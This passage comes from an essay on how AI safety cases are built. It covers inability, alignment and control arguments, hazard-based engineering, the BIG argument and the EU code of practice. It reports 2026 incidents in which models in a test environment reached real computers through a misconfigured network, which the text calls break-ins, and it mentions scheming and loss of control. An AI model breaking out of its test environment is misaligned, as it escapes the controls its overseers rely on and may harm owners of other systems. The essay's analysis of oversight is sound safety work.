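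Bowman argues that the usual structure of an AI safety case no longer works for current models. Researchers had expected to rely on one of three arguments: that a model cannot do serious harm, that it is aligned and would not try, or that the company's controls would stop it. The pilot report found that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, so the first argument was no longer enough. The evidence for alignment and control was too incomplete to suffice alone. Anthropic's eight-pathway analysis combines all three arguments, which is more realistic but leaves more steps that could fail.

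Feakins, Habli and Morgan want AI developers to use more methods from established safety engineering and to begin by identifying hazards. AI safety cases have often started from a feared trait, such as scheming, and argued that a model does not have it. Engineers who start from hazards ask what dangerous states the whole system could get into, whatever the cause.

The 2026 incidents show the difference. An engineer reviewing the test environment could have listed "the model can reach real computers" as a hazard without any theory of misalignment. Obvious causes include a misconfigured network, and checking the connection before each test is an obvious precaution. Anthropic wrote in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Hindsight makes the hazard look more obvious than it was, but leaving a connection open is a much more ordinary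 failure than most of the eight pathways.

Starting from hazards is also difficult, because a general-purpose model has so many uses. A team can list the hazards of an insulin pump in a few meetings, but a list for a model that writes software, advises patients and runs experiments might never end. Pathways to catastrophe help a company decide what to examine first, but they are less useful for deciding what to leave unexamined.

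Habli and other researchers at the University of York have proposed a broader structure called the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case combines the social, ethical and technical parts so that reviewers can trace how they connect. A grounded case follows established safety practice and accounts for the setting where people use the system. Such an argument about a cybersecurity test would have to consider the owners of other computers on the network. It would also be much longer than a report on catastrophic risk, and readers might find it harder to tell which parts mattered most.

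The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has signed it. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

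The fixed part of this list stops a company from leaving out a well-known danger. It includes cyber offence, which has no chapter in Anthropic's risk reports, though Anthropic says it uses separate documents to meet regulatory requirements that go beyond those reports. The duty to look further addresses the completeness premise, but companies can put very different amounts of effort into it. A regulator can check that a company followed a process and recorded the results, but has no complete list to compare them with.

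The code requires companies to consider what they know about similar models as well as their own. This can be useful, as Anthropic's search in July shows. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure and by the following day had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April.
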